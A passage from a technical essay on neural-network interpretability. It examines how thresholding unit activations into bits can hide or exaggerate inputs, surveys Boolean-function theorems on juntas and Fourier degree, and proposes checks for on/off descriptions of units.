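| 0 | 0 | 25% | 0 | off | off |
| 0.2 | 0 | 22.5% | 0.2 | off | off |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5% | 5 | on | off |
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 2 | on | on |
| 0.2 | 1 | 22.5% | 2.2 | on | on |
| 5 | 1 | 2.5% | 7 | on | on |

With the typical value in place, the unit is on exactly when b is 1. This rule ignores a and is right on 97.5% of inputs, but a supplies 54% of the variance of the weighted sum, more than b does. It also produces the unit's strongest activations, which are 4 and 6 when a is 5 but at most 1.2 otherwise. Someone would therefore conclude that the unit responds to a if they labelled it by its top activations, but to b if they binarized its inputs.

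Using a truth table instead of a fixed "on" value doesn't help. When a is on and b is off, the unit is off in 90% of cases, so the best Boolean function of the two input bits also doesn't depend on a. Raising the threshold for a to 1 does help, because a's bit is then on only when a is 5, and the unit computes "a OR b" on every input.

The same substitution can also exaggerate an input. If the unit's weights stay the same but a is 5 in 20% of the cases where it is on, instead of 10%, the mean "on" value of a rises to 1.16. That is enough to turn the unit on without b, so the description becomes "a OR b", with the threshold for a still at 0. This description is wrong whenever a is 0.2 and b is 0, which is 20% of inputs. The simpler rule "b" would be wrong on only 5%.

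### Weak inputs that look strong

Thresholding the output can make an input look far more important than its effect on the activation, even when the inputs are exact bits. In the sum x1 + x2 + 0.1x3, with inputs of −1 or 1, the total variance is 1 + 1 + 0.01 = 2.01, and x3 accounts for 0.5% of it.

| x1 + x2 | Sum when x3 = −1 | Sum when x3 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
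| −2 | −2.1 | −1.9 |

In the middle row, x3 alone decides the sign. This row applies whenever x1 and x2 differ, which is half the time, so x3 has an influence of 1/2. The influences of x1 and x2 are also 1/2, because the sign is the majority vote of all three inputs. The function would be the same if the weight of x3 were 0.001 or 1.9.

How misleading this is depends on what the unit outputs. A step unit outputs only the sign, so x3 has as much effect on the rest of the network as x1. A ReLU unit with these weights outputs 0 or 0.1 when x3 decides the bit, and 1.9 or 2.1 when x1 and x2 are both 1. Unless a later unit is very sensitive to small values, x3 will hardly affect the rest of the network, and a formula that treats it as equal to x1 and x2 overstates its role. A bit that depends on x3 is also easily flipped, since its margin is only 0.1.

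High thresholds can exaggerate weak inputs in the same way. If the unit in the earlier example, with one weight of 30 and 99 weights of 1, counts as on only when the sum exceeds 53, it is on for about 0.4% of inputs, close to the top 0.5% that Network Dissection uses. For the unit to be on, the large input must be 1 and the small inputs must add up to at least 25. The influence of the large input is then about 0.008 and that of each small input about 0.002, a ratio of less than 4 to 1, compared with about 1,250 to 1 when the threshold is 0. A researcher who looked only at top activations would find the small inputs unusually active and could easily overestimate their importance.

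Both distortions occur because a bit records only which side of the threshold an activation is on. Even a large change in activation leaves the bit the same if it doesn't cross the threshold, while a tiny change that does cross it flips the bit.

### Other reasons a unit can look simple

Besides thresholding, three features of the data can make a description mention too few inputs, and they need different remedies.

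Some inputs rarely vary. Suppose a unit computes x1 OR x4, where x1 is on half the time and x4, independently, is on 1% of the time. The formula "x1" is then right on 99.5% of inputs, and x4 supplies only 4% of the variance of x1 + x4. Yet x4 has an influence of 1/2, because flipping it changes the output whenever x1 is off. Its share of the variance is low because it is rarely on, not because of a threshold. On data where x4 is on more often, the formula "x1" would be wrong more often.

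Other inputs vary together. If x1 and x2 are equal in every example, a unit that computes x1 AND x2 always gives the same output as a copy of x1. Setting x2 to 0 while x1 stays at 1 would turn the unit off and reveal the difference, but no example in the data has these values. It is also ambiguous how much of the variance each input accounts for. If x1 and x2 are always equal, and are −1 and 1 equally often, x1 + x2 has a variance of 4, while each input has a variance of 1. The remaining 2 comes from their covariance, and there is no unique way to divide it between them.

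The truth table may also have gaps. A unit with 20 input bits needs a table of 1,048,576 rows (*Exposing Hardware Building Blocks to Machine Learning Frameworks*, 2020), and a dataset of 50,000 examples can cover at most 5% of them. *NullaNet* (Nazemi, Pasandi and Pedram, 2018) deals with this by building each unit's table only from the input patterns that occur in training. The other rows are left as "don't-cares", which a program can fill with whatever values give the shortest formula. For example, if x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 1 never occurs, then x1 OR (x2 AND x3) simplifies to x1, so one missing row out of eight removes two inputs from the formula.

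This helps Nazemi and colleagues, who want small circuits that run without loading weights from memory. It is less useful for finding out what a unit depends on, because the formula's length partly reflects what the dataset leaves out.

Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026) measured the size of this effect in *TT-Sparse*. They trained models on 28 tabular datasets, using units that each select a few bits, take their weighted sum and output one bit. They then reduced every unit to its shortest formula twice, once using the complete truth table and once treating unseen rows as don't-cares. They measured a formula's size by counting its literals, which are mentions of an input or its negation.

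| Inputs per unit | Literals, complete table | Literals, unseen rows left free |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 3.02 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 5.57 | 3.40 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 5.06 |
| 6 | 19.24 | 7.13 |

With six inputs, leaving the unseen rows free removes almost two thirds of the literals, although the weights and thresholds are the same in both columns. A formula from a real dataset may therefore look short partly because its author filled in the unseen rows with whatever values shortened it.

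Missing data also make influence hard to measure. Ghoukasian and Kratsios estimate it from pairs of examples that differ in exactly one bit. Among 50,000 random examples with 20 bits each, there would be about 1,200 such pairs for each input, but with 30 bits there would be about one. For a trained unit, one can instead flip the input and compute the new output, though the result may describe input combinations that the network never encounters.

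Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) combined all of these simplifications in *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate*. They converted the language models DistilGPT2 and BERT into logic circuits that sort tweets by emotion. They merged features that always switch together, treated unseen rows as don't-cares, and kept only rules that the data supported beyond the noise. After converting each layer, they retrained the layers below it.

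The resulting rules can be short. In one example, the last token of a crying emoji gets a certain internal label if five conditions hold, several of which involve words like "cry" and "exhausted". The circuit for DistilGPT2 labels 66.5% of test tweets correctly, compared with 74.7% for the original model and 64.0% for a simple method that adds up a weight for each word piece. It gives the same answer as the original on about 70% of tweets. The rules describe a new system that has learned to do a similar job, so a rule with five conditions doesn't show that any part of DistilGPT2 has only five inputs. The length of the rules shows how much one can simplify the job at this level of accuracy.

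### How many inputs trained units have

These examples show that thresholding can hide or exaggerate inputs, but not how often it does so in trained networks. To find out, one would take a set of trained units and count the inputs that noticeably affect each unit's activation and the inputs that affect its bit. Studies that make both counts for the same units are hard to find, if any exist, but several related measurements give partial answers.

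Li, Kratsios and colleagues trained ReLU networks on truth tables. Units in the first hidden layer receive the input bits directly, so no earlier threshold affects them. Only about 10% of these units took only two values, but after binarization 46% to 48% exactly matched a function of at most two input bits. On average, the best such function for a unit matched its binarized output on about 94% of truth-table rows.

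Nearly half the bits appear to depend on two inputs or fewer, while most activations appear to vary in ways that a bit can't express. The share of bits that depend on so few inputs is probably inflated, because this test used the same threshold that turns many ReLU units into the constant TRUE. A constant bit depends on no inputs, because the threshold has hidden all of their effects. The team also didn't report how many inputs affected each activation, so we can't compare the counts before and after thresholding.

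For the two-input units in *TT-Sparse*, we can work out how many used only one input. Each non-constant unit depends on one or both inputs, and its shortest formula contains one literal for each input it depends on. An average of 1.73 literals therefore means that about 73% of the units used both inputs and 27% used only one. In some of the units that used one, the other input may have had a nonzero weight that was too small to change the bit, like x2 in (4/5)x1 + (3/5)x2. In others, its weight may have been zero, since Soegeng and colleagues pruned small weights after training. For larger units, the number of literals is a poor guide to the number of inputs, because a formula can include the same input several times. Written as an OR of ANDs, x1 AND (x2 OR x3) has four literals but three inputs.

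Another of their experiments suggests that an on/off bit can still depend on many inputs. They trained similar units with connections to all the inputs, penalized large weights, and then pruned until each unit had few enough inputs for a truth table. Performance was worse than when they limited the number of inputs from the start. On a diabetes dataset, for example, the AUC was 0.68 instead of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of cases. They conclude that units without a limit spread information over all their connections and learn functions of many inputs. This evidence is indirect, since it measures the damage from pruning and not the influence of each input. Still, the drop in performance is hard to explain if most of those bits had depended on only a handful of inputs.

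In the small networks that Adler and colleagues studied, each unit helps compute several formulas, so we should expect a unit to depend on more inputs than a single neat formula would have. For example, one unit might compute ReLU(x2 + x3 + x4 + x6 − 1) to help with both "x3 AND x6" and "x2 AND x4". It turns on when any two of the four inputs are on, including pairs such as x2 and x3 that match neither formula. The network can still tell the formulas apart by combining several units, each shared by different pairs. But this unit's bit depends on four inputs, so labelling it "x3 AND x6" would hide two of them.

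For large language models, the available counts are of units per task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the units Llama 3.1 8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the correct verb form, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average activation. When they kept about 200 units, the preference was almost the same as in the full model. When they set those 200 units to their averages instead, most of it disappeared.

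That is a tiny part of a model with hundreds of thousands of such units, and Arora and colleagues found it without binarizing anything, so a description can be sparse without a threshold. But this sparsity is due to the task. The test sentences follow a few fixed templates, and the two sentences in each pair differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural, so most of what the model can represent hardly varies between them. The count also depends on which part of the model is measured. When they used a layer's outputs, which are weighted sums of its units' activations, they needed about 100 times as many numbers to get the same effect.

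None of this shows how many inputs each of the 200 units has. Thousands of inputs could each have a small effect on a unit, and in this experiment most of those inputs would be at their averages.

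## Why two-valued functions are pushed towards few inputs

Several theorems show that if a function has only two output values and is simple in some other respect, it depends, exactly or nearly, on few inputs. A function with graded outputs can be just as simple in that respect and still depend on every input. So when researchers find a short formula for a unit, part of the reason may be that they recorded its activations as bits.

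### Functions as sums of products

The theorems are easiest to state if inputs and bits take the values −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, and if every combination of inputs is equally likely. As O'Donnell (2012) explains in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, one can then write any function, with two-valued or graded outputs, as a sum of products of inputs, each with its own coefficient. This is the function's Fourier expansion, and each function has only one. For the majority vote of three inputs, it is

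½x1 + ½x2 + ½x3 − ½x1x2x3.

For example, if x1 and x2 are 1 and x3 is −1, this gives ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1. The degree of a function is the number of inputs in its longest product with a nonzero coefficient, so this function has degree 3.

The squares of the coefficients add up to the average of the squared output. For a function that outputs only −1 or 1, that average is 1, so each squared coefficient is a fraction of the total, called its Fourier weight. The majority vote of three inputs has 3/4 of its weight at degree 1 and 1/4 at degree 3. An input's influence is the sum of the squared coefficients of all the products that contain it.

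For the example unit, changing the inputs from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 gives:

| Quantity | Fourier expansion | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 0.5x3 | 1 |
| Activation h | 0.75 + 0.75x1 + 0.25x2 + 0.25x3 + 0.25x1x2 + 0.25x1x3 | 2 |
| Bit | x1 | 1 |

The pre-activation and the bit both have degree 1, but the pre-activation depends on three inputs and the bit on one.

### Why degree 1 leaves room for only one input

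A degree-1 function f = c0 + c1x1 + … + cnxn that outputs only −1 or 1 can depend on at most one input.

- Flipping x_i changes f by 2c_i, up or down. Two outputs of f can only differ by 0 or 2, so c_i must be 0, 1 or −1.
- The squares of all the coefficients add up to 1, so at most one coefficient is nonzero.
- Therefore f is a constant, a copy of one input, or the negation of one input.

*Degree 2 Boolean Functions on Grassmann Graphs* (2022) lists this result as folklore. The result requires two-valued outputs. The average of n inputs, (x1 + … + xn)/n, also has degree 1 and stays between −1 and 1, but it depends on all n inputs. With 100 inputs, flipping one input changes the average by 0.02, which the first step of the proof rules out for two-valued functions.

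A small change to the proof shows what happens between these extremes. Let f have degree 1 and stay between −1 and 1, and let g be the smallest gap between two different outputs. Any flip that changes f must change it by at least g, so each nonzero c_i has |c_i| ≥ g/2. The sum |c1| + … + |cn| is at most 1, because otherwise f would leave its range when every input matches the sign of its coefficient or when every input has the opposite sign. So f depends on at most 2/g inputs.

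| Evenly spaced output levels | Smallest gap | Most inputs a degree-1 function can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 11 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 101 | 0.02 | 100 |

The average of n inputs has n + 1 levels and reaches the limit exactly. Each extra level allows one more input, so the limit is tightest with two levels. *Sparse juntas on the biased hypercube* (2017) gives a version for higher degrees, in which a function is close to a junta if it takes its values from a fixed finite set and is close to having degree d.

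### Higher degrees and approximate versions

Nisan and Szegedy proved in 1994 that a two-valued function of degree d depends on at most d·2^(d−1) inputs, however many it receives. Wellens (2019), in *A tighter bound on the number of relevant variables*, outlines their proof:

- The influences of all the inputs add up to at most d, because each product's Fourier weight counts once for every input in it, and no product has more than d inputs.
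- The change in f from flipping x_i is itself a function of degree at most d − 1. If x_i matters at all, this function isn't zero everywhere, and a function of degree d − 1 that isn't zero everywhere is nonzero on at least 1 in 2^(d−1) inputs. So x_i has an influence of at least 1/2^(d−1).
- If every relevant input has at least that much influence and the total is at most d, there can be at most d·2^(d−1) of them.

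A two-valued function of degree 2 can depend on at most four inputs, and ½(x1x3 + x2x3 + x1x4 − x2x4) reaches that limit. It outputs x1x3 when x1 and x2 agree and x1x4 when they differ. Each input has an influence of 1/2.

For higher degrees, Nisan and Szegedy's limit is looser than necessary. *An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Relevant Variables* (Chiarelli, Hatami and Saks, 2018) lowered it to 6.614·2^d, and Wellens then lowered it to 4.416·2^d, which is below Nisan and Szegedy's limit from degree 9 upwards. The limit can't fall much further, because Chiarelli and colleagues also constructed functions of degree d with 3·2^(d−1) − 2 relevant inputs. At degree 10, the maximum is therefore between 1,534 and 4,521.

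A function's exact degree is fragile, since a single unusual row in its truth table can raise it. In 2002, Friedgut, Kalai and Naor proved an approximate version of the degree-1 result. *FKN, first proof, rewritten* (Friedgut, Kalai and Naor, 2021) gives a cleaner proof. If all but a share ε of a two-valued function's Fourier weight is at degree 0 or 1, the function agrees with a constant function, a single input or a negated input on all but a share of cases that is at most a fixed multiple of ε.

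If almost all of a function's weight is at degree 1, its degree-1 part L = c1x1 + … + cnxn must have a square close to 1 on most inputs, because the function's own square is always 1. But L² contains a cross term 2c_i·c_j·x_i·x_j for every pair of inputs, and these terms make L² vary unless one coefficient is much larger than the rest. With two equal coefficients of 0.707, for instance, L is 1.41, 0 or −1.41, so L² is either 2 or 0. With many small coefficients, L follows a bell curve centred on 0, whereas a two-valued function has two separate peaks. *Boolean functions whose Fourier transform is concentrated on pairwise disjoint subsets* (2015) uses this contrast to explain the theorem.

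Friedgut's junta theorem of 1998 uses total influence, the sum of the influences of all inputs, instead of degree. If a two-valued function has total influence I, some function of at most 2^(O(I/ε)) inputs matches it with a mean squared error of at most ε, where O(I/ε) means at most a constant times I/ε. The number of inputs n doesn't appear in this bound, so the theorem is especially useful when n is very large.

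The limit can be too large to constrain a single unit. With a total influence of 3 and an error of 0.1, I/ε is 30. Even if the hidden constant were only 1, the theorem would allow 2^30 inputs, about a billion, while a unit in a language model has a few thousand. The exponential growth is unavoidable in general. Biau (2026), in *Influence as soft sparsity*, gives the example of the "tribes" function, which divides n inputs into blocks of about log2(n) and outputs 1 if every input in at least one block is 1. Its total influence grows only like log(n), but a good approximation needs at least a constant multiple of n/log(n) inputs.

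### Thresholding can raise the degree

Thresholding doesn't always remove inputs. These theorems assume a bit that is already simple, and thresholding a simple sum doesn't always produce one. When inputs are −1 or 1, every unit's pre-activation has degree 1. The sign of x1 + x2 + x3, for example, is the majority vote, which has degree 3 and still depends on all three inputs.

With 101 inputs of equal weight, the effect is much larger. An input decides the vote only if the other 100 split evenly, which happens with probability 0.0796. This is the influence of each input, and for a majority vote it is also the input's degree-1 coefficient. The Fourier weight at degree 1 is therefore 101 × 0.0796² ≈ 0.64. The remaining 36% belongs to products of three or more inputs, although the sum before thresholding had no such products. None of the theorems gives a useful limit here:

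| Theorem | Condition on the bit | Majority vote of 101 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nisan and Szegedy | Low degree | Degree 101 |
| Friedgut, Kalai and Naor | Nearly all Fourier weight at degree 0 or 1 | 64% |
| Friedgut | Low total influence | 8.04 |

The majority vote is far from a junta. Someone who sees 51 of the 101 inputs can predict the result correctly only about 75% of the time, and needs to see roughly 90 to be right 90% of the time.

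The 64% figure is close to a general limit. If no single input has a large degree-1 coefficient, a two-valued function can have only slightly more than 2/π, or 63.7%, of its Fourier weight at degree 1. *A Sharp Small-Coefficient Variant of Khintchine's Inequality and the Sharp π/2 Theorem* (2026) proves that the excess is at most a constant times the square of the largest coefficient. For the majority vote of 101 inputs, the excess is 0.003 and the squared coefficient is 0.006. A two-valued function with 80% of its weight at degree 1 must therefore have at least one input with a large degree-1 coefficient.

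Raising the threshold lowers total influence, but this has little to do with how many inputs matter. *Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations* (Awasthi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) uses Daniel Kane's result that a thresholded weighted sum of n inputs that is on with probability p has a total influence of at most a constant times p√(n log(1/p)). If the unit with 101 equal weights counts as on only when at least 64 inputs are 1, it is on for 0.47% of input patterns, and its total influence falls from 8.04 to 0.27. By Friedgut's measure the bit is now very simple, and the constant answer "off" is right 99.5% of the time. But that answer is wrong every time the unit fires, and whether it fires still depends equally on all 101 inputs.

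### One dominant weight or many even ones

A unit's bit comes from thresholding a weighted sum, and for such functions there is a more informative result than for two-valued functions in general. It uses the critical index, which is the point in the list of weights after which no single weight dominates. To compute it, sort the weights from largest to smallest in absolute value. For each position i, let σ_i be the square root of w_i² + w_(i+1)² + … + w_n². The critical index is the first i for which |w_i| ≤ τσ_i, where τ is a small number that the user chooses. With τ = 0.15:

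| Weights | Critical index | Sign of the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 101 weights of 1 | 1 | Depends equally on all inputs |
| One weight of 30, 99 weights of 1 | 2 | Almost always equals the large input |
| One weight of 10, 99 weights of 1 | 2 | Equals the large input 84% of the time |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, … (20 weights) | None | Always equals the first input |

The inputs before the critical index form the head, and the others form the tail. If the critical index is very large, the head alone nearly determines the bit. Each input before the index removes more than a fraction τ² of the remaining squared weight. With τ = 0.15, that is at least 2.25% per input, so after 200 inputs at most about 1% is left, and the tail is rarely large enough to change the result.

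If the critical index is small, the unit's behaviour depends on whether the head inputs nearly settle the outcome. Fixing them shifts the threshold that the unit compares with the tail, which roughly follows a bell curve. With a weight of 30 in the head, the tail almost never reverses the sign, so the bit is almost constant for either value of the large input. With a weight of 10, the tail often reverses the sign, and a small group of inputs isn't enough to predict when. *Fooling functions of halfspaces under product distributions* (2010) states the general result, which goes back to Rocco Servedio. Every thresholded weighted sum has a limited number of head inputs, and setting them at random leaves a function close either to a constant or to a threshold on an evenly spread sum.

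Diakonikolas, Jaiswal and colleagues used this division into cases in *On the Distribution of the Fourier Spectrum of Halfspaces* (2012) to connect dependence on few inputs with resistance to noise. If each input flips independently with 1% probability, a function that copies one input flips 1% of the time, while a majority vote over many inputs flips about 6.4% of the time. They proved that a thresholded sum that flips sufficiently less often than a majority vote must be close to a function of few inputs (a junta).

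The junta has at most a constant times (1/ε²)·log(1/ε)·log(1/δ) inputs, where ε is the noise rate and δ is the share of outputs that the junta may get wrong. This is far smaller than the limit for two-valued functions in general, which is exponential in 1/ε. But at a noise rate of 1%, 1/ε² alone is 10,000, so the guarantee wouldn't restrict a unit with 3,072 inputs. For a particular unit, computing the critical index from its weights is more useful.

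### What carries over to activations

None of the theorems about bits limits how many inputs affect the activation. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture Is True For Random Restrictions* (2024) notes that the best approximation of a graded function using only a chosen set of inputs is the function's average over all other inputs. Its mean squared error is exactly the sum of the squared coefficients of every product that contains an input outside the set. Keeping only x1 loses nothing for the example unit's bit, but for its activation it drops four coefficients of 0.25. The error is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, or 31% of the variance, the same share that two-level substitution lost.

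Functions with graded but bounded outputs are also pushed towards few inputs, though less strongly. *On the Fourier tails of bounded functions over the discrete cube* (Dinur, Friedgut and colleagues, 2006) proves that a function with outputs between −1 and 1 is within a mean squared error ε of a function of at most 2^(O(k))/ε² inputs, provided that its Fourier weight above degree k is less than exp(−O(k² log k)/ε). If the hidden constant is 1, that limit is below 10^−17 for k = 5, whatever the value of ε. The condition for two-valued functions is far looser. By an earlier theorem of Jean Bourgain's, their weight above degree k only needs to be less than roughly 1/√k, which is 0.45 for k = 5. Dinur and colleagues also constructed bounded functions showing that their condition can't be made much weaker.

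The theorem's measure of error creates a further difficulty. The average of 100 inputs has a variance of only 0.01, so the constant 0 approximates it with a mean squared error of 0.01. By that measure, the average is close to a function of no inputs, although it depends on 100. A later unit could multiply it by a weight of 10 and receive a signal with a variance of 1. This scaled function, (x1 + … + x100)/10, can be as large as 10, so the theorem does not cover it. Dinur and colleagues use this type of function as their example of why no similar result holds without a bound.

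Biau proved a result similar to Friedgut's theorem for monotone functions, whose output never falls when an input rises. For functions with outputs between 0 and 1, Biau defines an input's influence as the average rise in the output when that input goes from 0 to 1. If the influences add up to K, some function of 2^(O(K/ε)) of the inputs approximates the original with a mean squared error of at most ε. The result covers any single ReLU unit with two-valued inputs, once we swap the two values of each negatively weighted input and divide the activation by its maximum.

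But functions with equal total influence can depend on very different numbers of inputs. The example unit's activation, divided by its maximum of 2.5, has influences of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, while its bit has influences of 1, 0 and 0. Both sets add up to 1. Biau points out that the influences also add up to 1 for an average of any number of inputs.

For a real unit, these theorems support statements such as "a few inputs predict the activation to within this squared error, relative to its largest possible value". They don't imply that if the bit depends on three inputs, the activation does too, or that the remaining inputs have no effect on later layers.

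### Inputs that are not fair coin flips

The theorems in their basic form also assume that inputs are independent and equally likely to take either value. *Fooling functions of halfspaces under product distributions* extends the critical-index result to graded inputs, as long as they are independent and extreme values aren't too common. For the other theorems, making one value moderately more likely than the other only changes the constants, but making it much more likely changes the conclusion.

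Severe imbalance between on and off is common in trained networks. Awasthi and colleagues cite measurements in which a given input activates as few as 3% of the units in a transformer's layers. Suppose a later unit computes the OR of 100 such bits, each independently on 1% of the time. The OR is on 63% of the time, so always guessing "on" is wrong 37% of the time, and no function of only ten of the inputs can do better. If inputs are added and each becomes rarer in proportion, the total influence stays low, so a version of Friedgut's theorem for rare inputs can't guarantee that the function is close to a junta.

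Liu and Meng (2026), in *Bounded Relative Boundary Implies Narrow DNF Approximation*, proved Friedgut's 1999 conjecture that a monotone two-valued function with rare inputs is close to an OR of ANDs in which each AND has a limited number of inputs. In the example, the complete formula mentions 100 inputs, but a single "on" input is enough to explain why the OR is on, and a different input may explain it each time.

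Rare inputs also weaken the result for functions that are nearly of degree 1. If x1 and x2 are 0 or 1 and each is independently on 1% of the time, x1 + x2 equals x1 OR x2 except when both are on, which happens once in 10,000 cases. A function can therefore be two-valued and almost exactly a sum while depending on two inputs. *Friedgut–Kalai–Naor theorem for slices of the Boolean cube* (Filmus, 2014) shows that for very rare inputs the theorem can guarantee only a small junta (a function of a few inputs) rather than a function of one input.

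Dependence between inputs can remove the limit. Filmus and Ihringer (2018), in *Boolean constant degree functions on the slice are juntas*, studied inputs in which a fixed number of the n bits are 1. A two-valued function of degree 1 still depends on at most one input if at least two bits are 1 and at least two are 0. But if exactly one bit is 1, every function has degree 1. A list that marks which of 50,000 tokens appears at a given position in a text has this form. A unit that takes this list as input could have a weight of 1 for half of the tokens and −1 for the others. Its weighted sum would always be −1 or 1, and reproducing it would require at least 25,000 of the inputs.

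## How to check an on/off description, and what to use when it fails

The theorems rarely give a useful limit on how much an on/off description of a trained unit loses, but one can measure this directly. The measurement requires a set of inputs, the unit's activations on them, and the later units that receive those activations.

### Inputs and threshold

The results of the check depend on the inputs, so choosing them is the first step. It is best to keep some for testing and to add a second test set from a different source. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, 2026) searched five language models for a single number in an attention head's output that shows when the model is retrieving a domain name or IP address from its prompt. On held-out prompts from the original source, the best number had an AUC of at least 0.97 in four of the five models. On records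 from another source, it did worse than guessing in three of the five, while detectors that used whole heads stayed above 0.97.

The remaining steps should then be run at several thresholds, such as zero and a few quantiles of the unit's positive activations. Anyone who picks the best threshold should pick it on one part of the data and report results on another.

### The lowest error of any Boolean rule

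The closure test described earlier groups cases by their input bits. Let P(p) be the share of cases with pattern p, and q(p) the share of those in which the unit is on. A Boolean rule has to give one answer for the whole group, so the best it can do is follow the majority. Its error is

E = sum over all patterns of P(p) · min(q(p), 1 − q(p)).

No Boolean rule can do better on these cases, however long its formula is. If E is 0, closure holds on them.

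D is the chance that two random cases with the same pattern give different output bits. Within a group, this chance is 2q(1 − q), which is between one and two times the smaller of q and 1 − q. E is therefore between D/2 and D.

For a unit with thousands of inputs, almost every pattern occurs only once, and E comes out as 0 because each case is compared only with itself. An alternative is to keep a case's input bits but replace each activation with one from another case in which that input had the same bit. The share of replacements that flip the unit's bit estimates D. This estimate can be too high because the replacements combine magnitudes that never occur together. In the earlier network with p and q, for example, some replacements would flip the unit's bit even though closure holds on every real input.

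E is hard to interpret without knowing the error from always guessing the more common answer. For a unit that is on 1% of the time, always guessing "off" gives an error of only 1%. The F1 score is a useful addition for such units. When Oikarinen and colleagues deleted half of the labels from a correct description, accuracy fell noticeably for only 24% of units, while F1 fell for 94%. The many cases where the unit was off dominated the accuracy score.

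### Two values in place of the activation

The next step is to replace each of the unit's activations with its average "on" or "off" value, depending on its bit, while leaving the network's other weights unchanged. We can then measure the share of the activation's variance that is lost, the share of cases in which a later unit's bit changes, and the change in the network's loss.

For one unit in a large network, the change in loss will often be tiny whether or not the bit is a good description, because the whole unit matters little. A second substitution gives it a scale. Replacing the activation with its overall average removes everything the unit contributes from case to case, so the share of the unit's effect that the bit preserves is

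1 − (change with two values) / (change with the average alone).

If replacing the neuron's activations with two values raises the loss by 0.010, and replacing them with their average raises it by 0.012, the bit preserves only about a sixth of their effect on the loss.

The next step is to retrain the later layers on the two values and, for comparison, give an unmodified copy of the network the same extra training. If the damage disappears, the layer's bits contain the information the task needs, but the original later layers were using the magnitude. If the damage remains, the bits probably lack some of that information.

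Swapping in an exact step function without retraining can reveal differences between networks that had similar accuracy before the swap. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) compares three ways of training image classifiers to produce nearly binary outputs. On CIFAR-100, their accuracies were 79.5%, 79.0% and 79.2% before the swap, and 79.5%, 78.7% and 70.7% after it.

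### Two counts of inputs

A count of relevant inputs needs a cut-off, and a cut-off for each input separately can mislead. In the earlier sum with one weight of 30 and 99 weights of 1, each small input supplies only 0.1% of the variance, but together they supply 10%. It is safer to count how many inputs one needs in total:

- for the bit, the smallest number of inputs whose best rule removes 95% of the majority guess's error
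- for the activation, the smallest number of inputs that explain 95% of its variance

The first count is 1 for the sign of that sum, and the second is 51 for the sum itself. Reporting only the first count would leave out 50 inputs.

### The procedure on the example unit

Suppose a neuron computes h = ReLU(3x1 + x2 + x3 − 2.5) from three binary inputs, and all eight input combinations are equally common. If the next unit is on when h > 1, it is on for three of the eight combinations, so always guessing "off" is wrong 37.5% of the time.

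| Quantity | Threshold for h at 0 | Threshold for h at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for the bit of h | x1 | x1 AND (x2 OR x3) |
| Lowest error for the bit of h, given the input bits | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest error for the next unit's bit, given the bit of h | 12.5% | 0% |
| Variance of h lost with two values | 31% | 13% |
| Next unit's error with two values | 12.5% | 0% |
| The same, after retraining the next unit on h alone | 12.5% | 0% |
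| The same, if it can also use copies of x2 and x3 | 0% | 0% |
| Inputs needed for the bit of h, and for h itself | 1 and 3 | 3 and 3 |

The threshold that gives the shortest rule predicts the next unit less accurately. Replacing h with its overall average, 0.75, would keep the next unit off in every case, an error of 37.5%. Compared with that baseline, the bit at a threshold of 0 preserves two thirds of the effect of h on this unit.

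A later unit that is on only when h > 2 shows why the comparison should include the majority guess. At both thresholds, the best guess of this unit's bit from the bit of h is wrong 12.5% of the time. The unit is on in only one case out of eight, so always guessing "off" is also wrong 12.5% of the time, and knowing the bit of h doesn't improve the guess.

### Untrained networks and random units

A good score doesn't show that training gave the unit a special role. Part of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which are sparse coders that rebuild a layer's own activations. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained models.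 In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. Descriptions scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders.

The whole check is therefore worth running on an untrained network too. Its weights should have the same typical size as the trained ones, since size affects how often units are on and how large their margins are. Heap and colleagues matched the sizes by drawing new weights with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. If an untrained unit passes as easily as a trained one, the on/off description may still be faithful, but it is little evidence of what the network learned.

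The other comparison is with random units that are on equally often. Kadir and colleagues compared their chosen number with numbers picked at random from attention heads, which have no natural "on" state to match. The random numbers had an average AUC between 0.65 and 0.75. The chosen number did far better in four models, but in Qwen3-8B it scored 0.67, no better than a random one. As with Balogh's group of eight units, the control should come from a search similar to the one that found the chosen number.

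### Richer descriptions

| Description | Failure it repairs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gate times a linear function | Later units depend on how strongly the unit is on | One weight for each input kept |
| Three or more levels | Later units switch at different activations | A rule and a meaning for each level |
| Activation ranges | The unit responds to different concepts at different strengths | A label, and a separate test, for each range |
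| Weighted sum of concepts | Many concepts each raise the activation somewhat | A detector and a weight for each concept |

Every ReLU unit is exactly a gate times a linear function, as in h = x1(0.5 + x2 + x3), but this description is as long as the original formula if it includes all the weights. It saves effort only if the gate has a short rule or some of the weights can be dropped. Replacing x3 with its average of 0.5 gives x1(1 + x2). This loses 15% of the variance of h, half as much as the best two-value description with a threshold of 0. But it still gets the next unit wrong for one of the eight inputs, (1, 0, 1), where it gives exactly 1 and h is 1.5.

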